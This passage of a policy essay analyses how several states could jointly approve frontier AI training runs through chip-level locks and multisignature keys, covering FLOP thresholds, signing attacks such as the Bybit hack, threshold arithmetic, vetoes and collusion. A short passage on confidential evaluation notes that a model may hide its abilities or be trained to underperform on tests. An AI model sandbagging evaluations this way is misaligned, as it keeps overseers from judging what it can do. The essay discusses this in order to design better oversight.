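Reinforcement learning makes it less clear which operations count as training. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts can take most of the computation, and it is the same kind of computation as answering users. According to Epoch AI, generating attempts took four times as much computation as adjusting the weights in INTELLECT-2, a model trained this way over the internet.

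Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on attempts and 2 × 10^25 on adjustments. The total reaches the 10^26 threshold, but a rule that counted only adjustments would record a fifth of it. The FLOP log includes both, because the attempts arrive at the training chips with their logs attached. Petrie and Aarne note that failed attempts might not be counted if a chip never sends them on. If the chip later sends a successful attempt in the same session, its log includes the earlier failures. But if the chip sends nothing before its next restart, its work is not counted.

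The chips that generate attempts need little contact with one another, so the small groups of chips that a baseline ruleset would exempt from approval could do this work. To close this gap, guarantee processors would have to treat text from exempt groups as outside data when it reached a training cluster.

### When the threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Rahman uses an estimate that efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 a little over two years from now, and a company could train it without approval. Even if an international agreement slowed efficiency gains to 50 per cent a year, this tenfold drop would take less than six years.

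Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms help everyone, so developers with the most computing power will probably stay ahead. The states could then let the threshold rise with the frontier instead of tying it to a fixed level of capability. This makes sense if they mainly fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead. If they fear a specific ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, and more developers will need approval.

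Falling thresholds also require quick decisions. Under MIRI's treaty, a technical body could change the FLOP limits immediately when delay would threaten security. MIRI says the change would last 30 days unless the treaty's council objected. But the basic flexHEG configuration requires every approver to sign a new version of the rules. The five states could agree unanimously on a range, perhaps 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, and let three of them move the threshold within it.

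### What signers need to know

Besides the size of the run, a responsible government would ask what the model is for, what data and methods the company will use, how the company will test the model, and who will receive the weights. But a rival could use many of the answers to catch up.

| What a state might ask | What a full answer would reveal | How to check it privately | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
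| Is the run below the ceiling? | The company's budget and plans | Signed FLOP receipts | The states must trust the devices |
| Does the code do what the company says? | Its algorithms | A review by software on secure hardware | The reviewer may miss a well-hidden trick |
| Does the data include dangerous material? | Its sources | Hashes, with an audit of random samples | The auditor sees the samples |
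| What can the model do? | Its strengths and weaknesses | Confidential evaluation | The model may hide its abilities |

Petrie and colleagues describe how guarantee processors could combine detailed records into a simple claim, such as that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without disclosing the exact figure. For the code, Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running on secure hardware at the data centre could review the records without the details leaving the site.

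The model's abilities are the most important item, but the model does not exist when the company applies. The states would have to either judge a plan or approve the run in instalments. If each instalment covered 10^26 FLOP, the company would return every 11.6 days with a checkpoint for them to test. Petrie and colleagues describe an automatic version in which the chips run the tests during training and stop if the model scores above a limit.

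Confidential evaluation lets states test a model without the company handing over its weights and without the states revealing test questions that the company could use for training. Scher and Thiergart discuss an approach that loads the weights and the tests into a trusted execution environment, which runs only software that both sides have approved. The hash of the weights can confirm that the states tested the same model the company trained.

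Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough for this, and the attacks of autumn 2025 support their doubt. A developer can also train a model to do badly on tests, and better hardware would not solve that problem. Petrie and colleagues consider it a very difficult open problem, and add that checking for such training without exposing private details is also hard.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a device. The company commits to its private data with a hash, expresses the computation as a long list of equations, and produces a short proof that the committed data satisfies all of them. Anyone can check the proof without learning the data. However, producing a proof takes far more computation than the original calculation. Even a tenfold overhead would turn the 116-day run into more than three years of work for the same cluster.

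Proofs about small calculations are much more realistic. The company could prove that the 100,000 entries in its signed FLOP log add up to less than 10^27 without revealing the entries. The addition is trivial compared with training a model. However, the proof would be only as reliable as the guarantee processors that recorded the entries.

### Valid signatures on the wrong request

Officials can study one request carefully and unknowingly sign a different one. On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Bybit kept the money in a multisignature wallet that required approval from at least three people, and the hackers got the three signatures they needed without stealing a key.

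Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstruct the attack in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The hackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose website Bybit used to prepare transactions. They altered the site to behave normally except when Bybit's signers used it for this wallet. The signers' screens showed a routine transfer between the company's own accounts, but the site sent a different transaction to their signing devices. The devices probably displayed it in a form hard for people to read, and the signers confirmed it. The site then restored the original details, so the next signer saw nothing unusual.

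The transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one belonging to the hackers, who then emptied the wallet. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the problem was discovered only after the money had moved. The signatures were mathematically valid, and requiring three of them did not help because all the signers relied on the same website.

The five states would be exposed to the same attack if they all used one secretariat's software to read requests. Each state should use its own software, preferably from a different supplier, and calculate the hash of the request on a machine with no connection to the others. The signing device should show the contents of the approval in plain words on its own screen. Five of the six fields are short enough to read, except that the device could summarise a long chip list. Officials could compare the code hash with the one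 their own experts had calculated.

Rivas and colleagues also criticise Bybit for using a wallet that could do far more than transfer money. The states would make a similar mistake if they used the same keys to approve training runs and firmware updates. An official who thought she was approving a run could then sign new firmware that removed the approval requirement. Separate keys would prevent this if the chips accepted each key for only one purpose.

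They also suggest automatically checking signed transactions against fixed policies. For training runs, the chips could also wait 24 hours after receiving an approval while all five governments compared it with the request they had examined. The delay would add less than 1 per cent to a 116-day run, but the governments would need a way to cancel the approval before the wait ended. A chip's owner can block a cancellation message, so it would be safer to require a second, short confirmation from three states before the run could begin.

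## Choosing how many states must approve

The examples so far have let any three of five states approve a run. Requiring more or fewer signatures changes how the system is likely to fail. A false approval happens when thieves or colluding states gather enough signatures to approve a run that an honest vote would have refused. A blocked approval happens when an acceptable run cannot start because too many key holders have lost their keys, do not answer or refuse to sign.

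Under an m-of-n rule, a false approval requires m keys, while blocking an approval requires n − m + 1 refusals or lost keys, because with one fewer, m states could still sign. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, which is six for the five states. Raising m by one therefore means that thieves must obtain one more key, but it also reduces by one the number of refusals or lost keys needed to block a run. This holds whether each state has a share of one split key or a complete key on a multisignature list.

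### The odds for five states

Suppose, for illustration, that each key has a 5 per cent chance of being in the wrong hands and a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when a request arrives, and that what happens to one key does not affect the others.

Let p be the chance that a key is in the wrong hands, q the chance that it is unavailable, and C(n, i) the number of ways to choose i states from n. The chance of a false approval is the sum of

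C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

for every i from m to n. The chance of a blocked approval is the sum of

C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j)

for every j from n − m + 1 to n.

Under the 3-of-5 rule, thieves can steal exactly three keys in ten different combinations, so the chance that they hold exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.00113. Adding the 0.00003 chance that they hold four or five, the chance that they hold at least three is about 0.12 per cent.

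| Rule | Keys needed for a false approval | Chance of a false approval | Refusals or losses that block a run | Chance of a blocked approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 23% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 41% |

If companies made 30 requests a year, a 3-of-5 rule would block about one request every four years, a 4-of-5 rule two or three a year, and a 5-of-5 rule about twelve a year.

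Requiring a fourth signature lowers the chance of a false approval by 0.11 percentage points but raises the chance of a blocked one by 7.3 points. It is worth requiring if a false approval would do at least 65 times as much harm as a blocked one. A fifth signature is worth requiring only if the harm would be more than about 11,000 times as great.

Blocking a run usually only delays a company, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies have spread. For the largest runs, it is therefore easy to defend treating a mistaken approval as hundreds of times worse than a mistaken block, and that ratio favours a 4-of-5 threshold. States that worry less about any single run would do better with 3-of-5.

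### The IACR election of 2025

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) lost the result of an election because decrypting it required private keys from all three trustees, and not all three were available. The association had used Helios, a voting system that encrypts the ballots. It explained in its announcement, which Gutmann (2025) reproduced in *When your security is too secure*, that requiring all three keys prevented any two trustees from colluding to fix the outcome or read individual votes.

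One trustee then permanently lost a key, so nobody could read the total of the encrypted votes. According to heise online's *WTF*, the month-long vote was meant to fill seven posts, and the association had to start again. The association also introduced a fixed procedure for handling keys, and the trustee resigned.

The association switched to a 2-of-3 rule for the new election, as Schneier (2025) reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Two trustees can now decrypt the votes without the third, which the original rule prevented. Readers pointed this out in comments on the article, and one suggested a 3-of-5 rule instead.

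| Rule | Chance that colluders or thieves can decrypt | Chance that nobody can decrypt |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 27% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |

With the same 5 and 10 per cent figures as before, 3-of-5 is better than 2-of-3 on both counts. Two colluding trustees cannot reach the threshold, and the scheme survives the loss of two keys, but the association would have to find two more people it trusts.

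### Allies that fail together

These figures assume that keys fail independently, but several governments' keys could fail for the same reason. Allies may buy HSMs from the same supplier, so that one flaw exposes several keys. The Bybit thieves exploited a similar weakness, since all the signers relied on one website. Allies also share intelligence, so one mistaken report could lead several of them to approve a dangerous run or refuse a safe one. A smaller ally may also vote the way its protector does.

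In *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (1990), Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, which helps to design US nuclear weapons, distinguished random failures from deliberate ones. Engineers protect a system against random breakdowns by adding spare devices. People, however, can fail deliberately and in secret, so organisations require two or more of them to agree. People can also coordinate deliberate failures, unlike random ones.

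Suppose that A and B always act together, so they contribute either two signatures or none. The pair has a 5 per cent chance of being controlled by thieves and a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable. Under the 3-of-5 rule, thieves who control the pair need only one more key, and the chance that they have both is 0.05 × (1 − 0.95³) = 0.0071. Thieves who don't control the pair need the keys of C, D and E, which adds 0.95 × 0.05³ = 0.0001. The total chance that thieves hold enough keys is about 0.73 per cent, six times the figure for independent states.

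The next table also covers the case where C and D form a second pair. Each cell gives the chance of a false approval, then the chance of a blocked approval.

| Rule | All five independent | A and B act as one | A and B act as one, and so do C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% / 0.86% | 0.73% / 2.8% | 0.73% / 2.8% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% / 8.1% | 0.04% / 12.5% | 0.25% / 19% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% / 41% | 0.0006% / 34% | 0.01% / 27% |

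If two of the five states are allied and act as one, the 3-of-5 rule is exactly as risky as a 2-of-3 rule among independent states. If three acted as one, the rule would be no safer than a single key, with a 5 per cent chance of a false approval and a 10 per cent chance of a blocked run. Unanimous rules, however, block fewer runs when states are allied, because fewer separate decisions can go wrong.

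Alliances strengthen the case for a higher threshold. If one pair of states is allied, requiring a fourth signature is worthwhile once a false approval is about 14 times as harmful as a blocked one, compared with 65 times if all the states are independent.

If m of n states must approve a run, a largest bloc of b states cannot approve one alone as long as m is at least b + 1, and cannot block one alone as long as m is at most n − b. With five states and blocs of two, only m = 3 meets both conditions. If one bloc has three members, no threshold meets both, and the group would need at least seven states. Rival blocs may well want the power to block, and a 4-of-5 threshold gives it to any two states acting together.

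Raising the threshold barely reduces the risk from a flaw common to every key. If there is a 1 per cent chance that thieves can exploit the same weakness in all five signing devices, the chance of a false approval is about 1.1 per cent under 3-of-5 and still 1 per cent under 5-of-5. Buying devices from different suppliers would reduce this risk more than requiring more signatures.

Adding independent members can reduce both kinds of failure. A 5-of-7 rule has a 0.0006 per cent chance of a false approval and a 2.6 per cent chance of a blocked one, both lower than under a 4-of-5 rule. However, seven governments take longer to agree than five. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as one collective approver, which would give them a stake in the system without adding many votes.

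### Rules that a plain count cannot express

A threshold treats all signers as interchangeable, but states in a treaty rarely are. Simmons imagined a treaty that required two members of a Russian control team and two members of an American one to agree. If each team had three members, a plain 4-of-6 rule would also accept three Americans and one Russian. Under Simmons's rule, extra signatures from one side cannot replace a missing signature from the other.

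In another example, an action needs approval from the United States and at least two of its three allies. *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* (Simmons, 1991) lists every possible rule for small groups, counting rules as the same if they differ only in which party plays which role. There are two possible rules for two parties, five for three, and 20 for four. Only four of those 20 depend solely on how many parties approve. For five parties, there are 180 possible rules, and five of them depend solely on the number of approvals.

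In cryptography, an access structure is the full list of groups that may act. Suppose that, of the five states, A and B form one bloc, C and D form another, and E belongs to neither. The states might require three approvals, including at least one from each bloc. This rule accepts eight of the ten possible trios and rejects the other two, A-B-E and C-D-E.

Giving some states more votes than others cannot produce every access structure. Benaloh and Leichter, in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, give the example of a secret that A and B can recover together, or C and D together, but no other pair can. Suppose the four states had weights a, b, c and d, and recovery required a total of k. Then a + b and c + d would each be at least k, so the four weights would sum to at least 2k. But A and C cannot recover the secret, and neither can B and D, so a + c and b + d would each be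 less than k. The four weights would then sum to less than 2k, which is a contradiction.

- A and B succeed, so a + b is at least k. C and D succeed, so c + d is at least k. All four weights therefore add up to at least 2k.
- A and C fail, so a + c is less than k. B and D fail, so b + d is less than k. All four weights therefore add up to less than 2k.

Both cannot be true. The same reasoning rules out weights for the requirement of one approval from each bloc.

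Secret sharing can nevertheless enforce any access structure in which adding a member never takes away a group's power to act. According to *Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing*, Ito, Saito and Nishizeki were the first to prove this, and Benaloh and Leichter simplified and extended their construction. The original method splits the key separately for each authorized group. For the five states' bloc rule, it would split the key eight times, into three pieces each time, for a total of 24 pieces. The number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of members, so Simmons saw the method more as a proof of what is possible than as a practical design.

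Some rules allow a much more compact split. Suppose the states wanted only one approval from each bloc, and the key was 11 modulo 17, as in the earlier example. A dealer could write 11 as 4 + 7, give 4 to both A and B, and give 7 to both C and D. Any state from one bloc and any state from the other could together recover the key, while A and B together would know only 4.

A multisignature list needs none of this mathematics, because the guarantee processor can apply the bloc rule directly. States that want complicated rules therefore have another reason to prefer a list to a threshold signature.

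### Building a rule from what each state will accept

International applications often have no dealer whom everybody trusts. *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes* (Ingemarsson and Simmons, 1991) describes a method that works without one and starts with a scheme that requires unanimity. Each party secretly picks a number, and the sum of all the numbers is the key. Each party then decides which groups of others may act on its behalf and splits its number among them.

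Suppose A and B give each other copies of their numbers, and C and D do the same. E splits its number so that any three of the other four can recover it. Together, these choices produce the five states' bloc rule, even though each state decided only who could act for it. A, C and E can approve a run because A also has B's number and C also has D's. A, B and E cannot, because they lack the numbers of C and D.

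This protocol reassembles the key, so it has the same weakness as any secret-sharing scheme that does. Distributed key generation starts similarly but keeps the key split.

Ingemarsson and Simmons also describe the trust that a threshold requires. Under a 2-of-3 rule, each party must trust the other two to act properly without it. Under 3-of-5, each state must accept that any of four trios could approve a run without its consent. Under 4-of-5, only the other four states acting together could do so, and under 5-of-5 no group could. A government that cannot accept all four trios should not agree to 3-of-5, even if its odds look good in a table.

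### Weighted votes and the sole veto

Weighted voting is a familiar way to give states unequal power. Each state has a certain number of votes, and an action needs k of the n total votes. Simmons's rule for the United States and its three allies fits this form. The United States gets two votes, each ally gets one, and an action needs four of the five, so approval requires the United States and at least two allies.

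If a state has w votes, the others have n − w. The state can block an action alone if n − w is less than k, so it needs at least n − k + 1 votes. In the example, that is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2, so the United States has a veto and no ally does. Aarne and Petrie put the number at n − k, which is one vote too few. Their figure would give each ally a veto, although the United States and the other two allies can reach four votes without that ally.

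Aarne and Petrie suggest that some large multinational companies might also have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. They worry that a coalition with enough votes could write rules that slow down the chips or models a particular state relies on, or could force a leading state to share its technology. They therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto. But they also see a case for letting a supermajority overrule a single state, because this could keep power from becoming too concentrated. States might accept such a rule if they did not know which of them it would constrain.

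Giving a state extra votes weakens security, because a thief who steals a key with two votes gains both. If A has two votes and C, D and E have one each, a rule requiring three votes has a 0.73 per cent chance of a false approval and a 2.8 per cent chance of a blocked one, the same as the 3-of-5 rule with an allied pair. A state could divide its votes among several representatives who were free to disagree, but Aarne and Petrie expect governments to make their representatives vote as a bloc.

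Shamir's scheme can also weight members' votes by giving some members extra shares. Simmons objected that the most powerful members would then have the most secret information to protect, perhaps more than they could manage. A multisignature list avoids this problem because the chip can store each member's number of votes beside their public key.

### Splitting a state's key among its own offices

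A state can choose its own internal approval rule without consulting the others. Simmons, in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, describes treaty controls in which each nation has its own team and decides how many team members must agree before the nation's approval counts. One country might require two officers, while another might use a more elaborate hierarchy.

Suppose each of the five states gives keys to three offices and signs only if at least two of them agree. If the earlier percentages apply to each office's key, a thief has a 0.73 per cent chance of controlling a given state's approval, and that approval has a 2.8 per cent chance of being unavailable. Under 3-of-5, the chance of a false approval then falls from 0.12 to 0.0004 per cent, and the chance of a blocked approval falls from 0.86 to 0.02 per cent. A thief would need at least six office keys, two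 in each of three states.

Those gains depend on the offices failing independently. This is realistic for lost devices and some thefts, but not for political decisions, because a head of government who wants to block a run or collude with another state can give all three offices the same order. Splitting keys internally therefore protects a state from accidents and disloyal officials, but does little to protect other states from its government.

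An internal rule can also cover a crisis in which senior officials are unreachable. Simmons describes military schemes in which either two senior officers or three junior ones can act. One senior and two junior officers should also be able to act, since a senior officer can take a junior one's place. A state could apply the same rule to ministers and their deputies, so that an attack on its capital would not block every pending request.

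### Different thresholds for different decisions

The four kinds of permission described earlier carry different risks, so the states could set a separate threshold for each. Petrie and Aarne's design allows for this, as different types of firmware update could need approval from different parties. The table gives one possible arrangement for the five states. Its last two rows follow Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, and the others are inferences from the arithmetic above.

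| Decision | Signatures needed | Refusals that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run | 4 | 2 |
| Continue after a test of the unfinished model | 4 | 2 |
| Continue with a routine instalment | 3 | 3 |
| Extend the current rules | 3 | 3 |
| Change the rules | 5 | 1 |

Requiring four signatures to start a run is reasonable because a mistaken refusal is easy to correct. The company can apply again after a few weeks, having spent little on computation. Aarne and Petrie note that some people would welcome a veto for every major power, since advanced AI could affect all of humanity. But if each state had a 10 per cent chance of refusal or loss, requiring unanimity would block about two runs in five.

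**Continuing a run.** If the states approve the 116-day run in ten instalments, the company needs nine renewals after the start, and a failed renewal interrupts the run. If each state independently has a 10 per cent chance of not signing each renewal, the chance of at least one interruption is 7 per cent when renewals need three signatures, 53 per cent when they need four, and 99 per cent when they need five. Asking for renewals a week early would reduce the interruptions caused by absent officials or broken devices, but not those caused by refusals.

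If every renewal needs only three signatures, continuing the run takes fewer signatures than starting it, even if tests halfway through reveal a dangerous ability that the states could not have foreseen. The states could therefore schedule two tests during the run and require four signatures for the renewal after each test and three for the other seven renewals. The chance of an interruption would then be 21 per cent.

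**Stopping a run.** The states cannot set a separate threshold for stopping a run against its owner's will, because the owner can block a stop order. The dependable way to stop a run is to refuse its next renewal, so the number of refusals needed depends on the threshold for continuing. If renewals require three signatures, three states must refuse. For two refusals to be enough, renewals must require four signatures.

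Under the arrangement in the table, two worried states can force a halt only at a test. If the tests follow the fourth and seventh instalments, the states might have to wait 46 days. Scheduling more tests could halve the wait but would raise the chance of an interruption.

Simmons considered a similar problem, in which a commander has given a missile battery the power to launch and wants to take it back. One solution is to change the missile's enabling code automatically, for example every day, so that earlier authorizations expire. The other is to have the battery enter a recall order, after which the missile controller produces a code proving that it has carried out the order.

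Changing codes correspond to expiring licences and work without the owner's help. A recall order needs the owner's cooperation, but it would suit a company that agrees to pause and wants to prove it. For a voluntary pause, the states could allow any one state to issue the request.

Changing the rules has to require at least as many states as any decision that the rules protect. If three states could change the firmware, they could replace the 4-of-5 rule for starting runs with a 3-of-5 rule and then approve any run on their own.

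Unanimity meets this condition but is vulnerable to accidents. If one state permanently lost its key, the states could never install new rules, even to replace the lost key. Three of them could keep extending the old rules, but these would become less and less suitable as AI changed. The IACR recovered from its lost key by holding another vote, whereas the states might have to replace their chips. Letting four states replace the fifth's key would solve the problem, but it would also let them take away the fifth's veto.

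Unanimity also makes it hard to tighten rules quickly. Aarne and Petrie discuss a ratchet that would only let rules become more permissive. This would protect owners from abusive updates but prevent states from responding to new dangers. A lower approval threshold for stricter rules would be more useful, but a chip has no general way to judge whether one set of rules is stricter than another.

A chip can, however, compare two numbers, so it could require three signatures to lower the FLOP threshold and four to raise it, within the unanimously agreed range suggested earlier. The range's lower limit would keep a coalition of three from using this power to bring small, ordinary projects under its control.

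## Vetoes, bargaining and collusion among key holders

In the percentages above, a refusal counts the same as a broken device. But governments refuse for a reason, and they can trade a signature for something they want. Their motives matter most where one state can block a decision alone, as any of the five can when a rule change needs every signature.

### Why major powers would want a veto

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand vetoes, partly because a coalition could otherwise write rules that hurt one of them. This argument assumes that no known mechanism can guarantee even-handed rules, and that an outvoted state could not ignore a hostile rule because its chips accept only firmware signed by the required states. The second assumption is weaker because chips with expired firmware could fall back to a baseline that permits most ordinary uses. The state could then reject the new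 rules and keep its hospitals and offices running. Aarne and Petrie think this fallback would make majority voting easier to accept, although no major power would tolerate indefinite exclusion from frontier research.

A right to leave would also protect E from hostile rules. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends letting states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members could still respond if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. Finke assumes that states do not hold keys to each other's chips. If they did, the firmware could release a state's chips four months after that state gave notice. E could then escape hostile rules without being able to stop anyone else, but the agreement would never bind an unwilling state for longer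 than four months.

The other argument for vetoes is about leverage:

1. A state that is falling behind in AI may still be strong militarily, but its bargaining position weakens as the leader pulls ahead.
2. It therefore has a reason to use force, or threaten it, while it still can.
3. A veto built into the leader's chips would last, because the leader cannot change the firmware alone.
4. The weaker state can afford to wait, and later bargain for a slower pace or shared technology.

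Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use such vetoes regularly. They compare the arrangement to a less explosive form of deterrence, in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. The leverage lasts only until the leader can make its own unlocked chips, so Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading the supply chain until no bloc can produce chips independently.

A leading state would prefer to offer a smaller concession, such as a verifiable promise not to develop technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. But inspectors might have to monitor the leader's entire research system to verify that promise. If an unforeseen weapon emerged later, the weaker states would by then have little left to bargain with.

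### What a veto costs

If all five states must sign each training run, the state most worried about AI decides which runs go ahead, but if all five must sign a stricter rule, the least worried state decides how strict it is. A government that wants caution should therefore favour giving each state a veto over training runs but not over new restrictions.

The bargaining power of a veto also depends on what happens when the parties fail to agree. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a technical body could exempt activities it considers safe from the training limits, but an executive council could veto the exemption, which would leave the limits in force. In the flexHEG designs, by contrast, a deadlock ends in a lockdown unless there is an extension, so a state could demand technology or an unrelated trade concession in return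 for its signature.

Majority extensions take this power away from A, but a group can still use it. With three approvers and an extension that needs two signatures, any two can refuse together and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome such pressure if it produced safer AI or a fairer distribution of its benefits.

One option is to accept vetoes but confine them to frontier development. If any key holder refused consent, research chips would stop, while chips that serve users would fall back to a baseline that rules out research. A refusal would then delay new models without shutting down essential services, so a threat to refuse would win fewer concessions. However, the separation is difficult to enforce because reinforcement learning relies heavily on the same kind of computation as answering users.

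Sastry and colleagues object to veto power because, in other areas, well-intentioned rules that give many parties a veto have blocked desirable progress, including progress towards the rules' own aims. They cite the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who calls such government "vetocracy".

### The unilateralist's curse

Sastry and colleagues also cite an argument for shared control. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that well-meaning people who can each act alone will act too often. If each estimates a project's value with some error, the most optimistic estimate decides whether it goes ahead. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few could do little harm, did so in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

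In the paper's model, each estimate is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a training run has a true value of −1, each state has a 15.9 per cent chance of mistakenly judging it beneficial. When five states can each start it alone, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.841^5 = 58 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in reverse when any member of a group can spoil a project. If a run is worth +1 and all five states hold a veto, the chance that at least one mistakenly refuses is also 58 per cent. The table extends their model to rules that require two, three or four approvals.

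| Rule | A run worth −1 goes ahead | A run worth +1 fails to win approval |
|---|---|---|
| Any state may act alone | 58% | 0.01% |
| 3-of-5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.01% | 58% |

The curse is therefore a good argument for shared approval but a poor one for giving every state a veto. Like the earlier percentages, these figures depend on the assumption that the states' errors are independent.

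A careful veto holder can correct for the curse. Its refusal changes the outcome only if everyone else has approved, so before refusing it should ask what it would believe if it knew that four other governments had judged the run beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when four people can each carry out a project alone, each should go ahead only if they estimate its value at more than 1. This assumes that good and bad projects are equally common and that true values vary as much as the errors in the estimates. By symmetry, each of four veto holders should refuse only runs that it rates below −1. The correction works among people who share a goal, but a key holder may have good reason to want a rival's beneficial run to fail.

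### Vetoes in the Security Council and the World Trade Organization

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can each veto any non-procedural resolution. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union often used this power in the Council's early years to keep new countries out of the United Nations. More recently the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on the war in Syria.

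Outsiders find it hard to establish why a state uses a veto. When the United States vetoed a 2011 resolution condemning Israeli settlements, it argued that the text would impede peace talks, and it may have believed this. A key holder could cite safety as an equally respectable reason to refuse a competitor's training run.

The dispute over UN membership ended in December 1955, when the Security Council agreed to a package of 16 new members, some friendly to the Soviet Union and others to the West. States with vetoes over training runs could make a similar trade by approving two runs together, even though each side considered the other's dangerous.

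The World Trade Organization is a closer parallel to permissions that expire. Members of its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, served fixed terms, and appointing a successor required consensus. The United States withheld its consent, and by December 2019 only one member remained. Hearing a case required three, so the body could take no new appeals, even though there had been no vote to close it. The European Union and several other members created a substitute appeal procedure in 2020, but owners of locked chips would find it much harder to arrange one.

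### Trading approvals

Suppose that A, B and C agree to approve one another's runs and refuse all of D's. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the three have all the signatures they need, while D can get only its own and E's. D and E cannot retaliate, because two refusals are not enough to block a run. The three could then demand access to D's best model in exchange for a signature.

Under 4-of-5, A, B and C could still block D, but they would need a signature from D or E for their own runs. D and E could refuse in return, which would give both sides a reason to settle. A group would need four members to exclude the fifth state without risking retaliation, and under 5-of-5 no group could. Higher thresholds give more states the power to retaliate, which discourages collusion but also produces more deadlocks.

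Even a multisignature list, which names the states behind each approval, does not record refusals. To fix this, the states could require every member that declines a request to publish a signed explanation.

**A shared seat for smaller states.** If the United States and China each hold one key and a group of nine smaller states shares a third, a 2-of-3 rule lets the group decide every dispute between the two great powers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on a recent proposal called Plan A, expresses doubt that either great power would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

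In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, which describes a joint US-Chinese regime that gives other countries less influence than a shared key would. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote some of the plan, calls these countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it produces.

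A shared key also needs an internal voting rule. If five of the nine states must agree, a great power could win the group's signature by offering aid or trade to five small governments. Requiring all nine to agree makes this harder, but it lets any one member withhold the group's signature. Under a 3-of-3 rule among the key holders, the smallest of the nine could then block a run that both great powers wanted.

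### When one state has freed its own chips

Vetoes are most dangerous when a state secretly unlocks its own chips and then refuses to sign for anyone else's. It could cite safety concerns for its refusals and train whatever it liked while the others looked for a way to unlock their chips.

How much damage A can do depends on the thresholds. If every licence or run needs all five signatures, A alone can halt its rivals' work. If four are enough, B, C, D and E can still license one another's chips and approve one another's runs. They would need A's signature to change the firmware, however, so any safeguards that slowed their work would remain. A withdrawal clause would free their chips after four months, but by then the 100,000-chip cluster could have finished its 116-day run.

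Aarne and Petrie hope that breaking the devices would require laborious physical work on each chip, which would limit A's lead. They cannot rule out a software flaw that would free a very large number of chips at once, and they warn that this possibility alone could make key states unwilling to join.

This danger is their main reason for preferring verification-only agreements, under which the other states' chips have no locks for state A to exploit. But if such an agreement collapses, every side has a large stock of unrestricted chips ready for dangerous training. The prospect of the resulting race might discourage a state from cheating.

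### Whether cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie set out in full the game-theoretic model mentioned earlier. Each of two players can keep to the agreement or secretly break it, and once one side discovers cheating, both race. The model uses four quantities:

- U(C), the value of continued cooperation, is set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, compared with cooperation.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
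- P(W|D) is the probability that the first side to defect wins, provided no catastrophe occurs.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0. Defection therefore does not pay if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, victory is worth 1.5 and cooperation is worth 1. At the limits given earlier, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and a 75 per cent chance that the defector wins, defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125, slightly more than cooperating. The break-even risk is 1 − 1/(1.5 × 0.75), or 11.1 per cent. Their appendix gives a more precise limit of 74 per cent for the defector's chance of winning, which makes cooperation the better choice at a 10 per cent risk.

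The next table shows how much the limit depends on the assumptions.

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Cheating pays if the defector's chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

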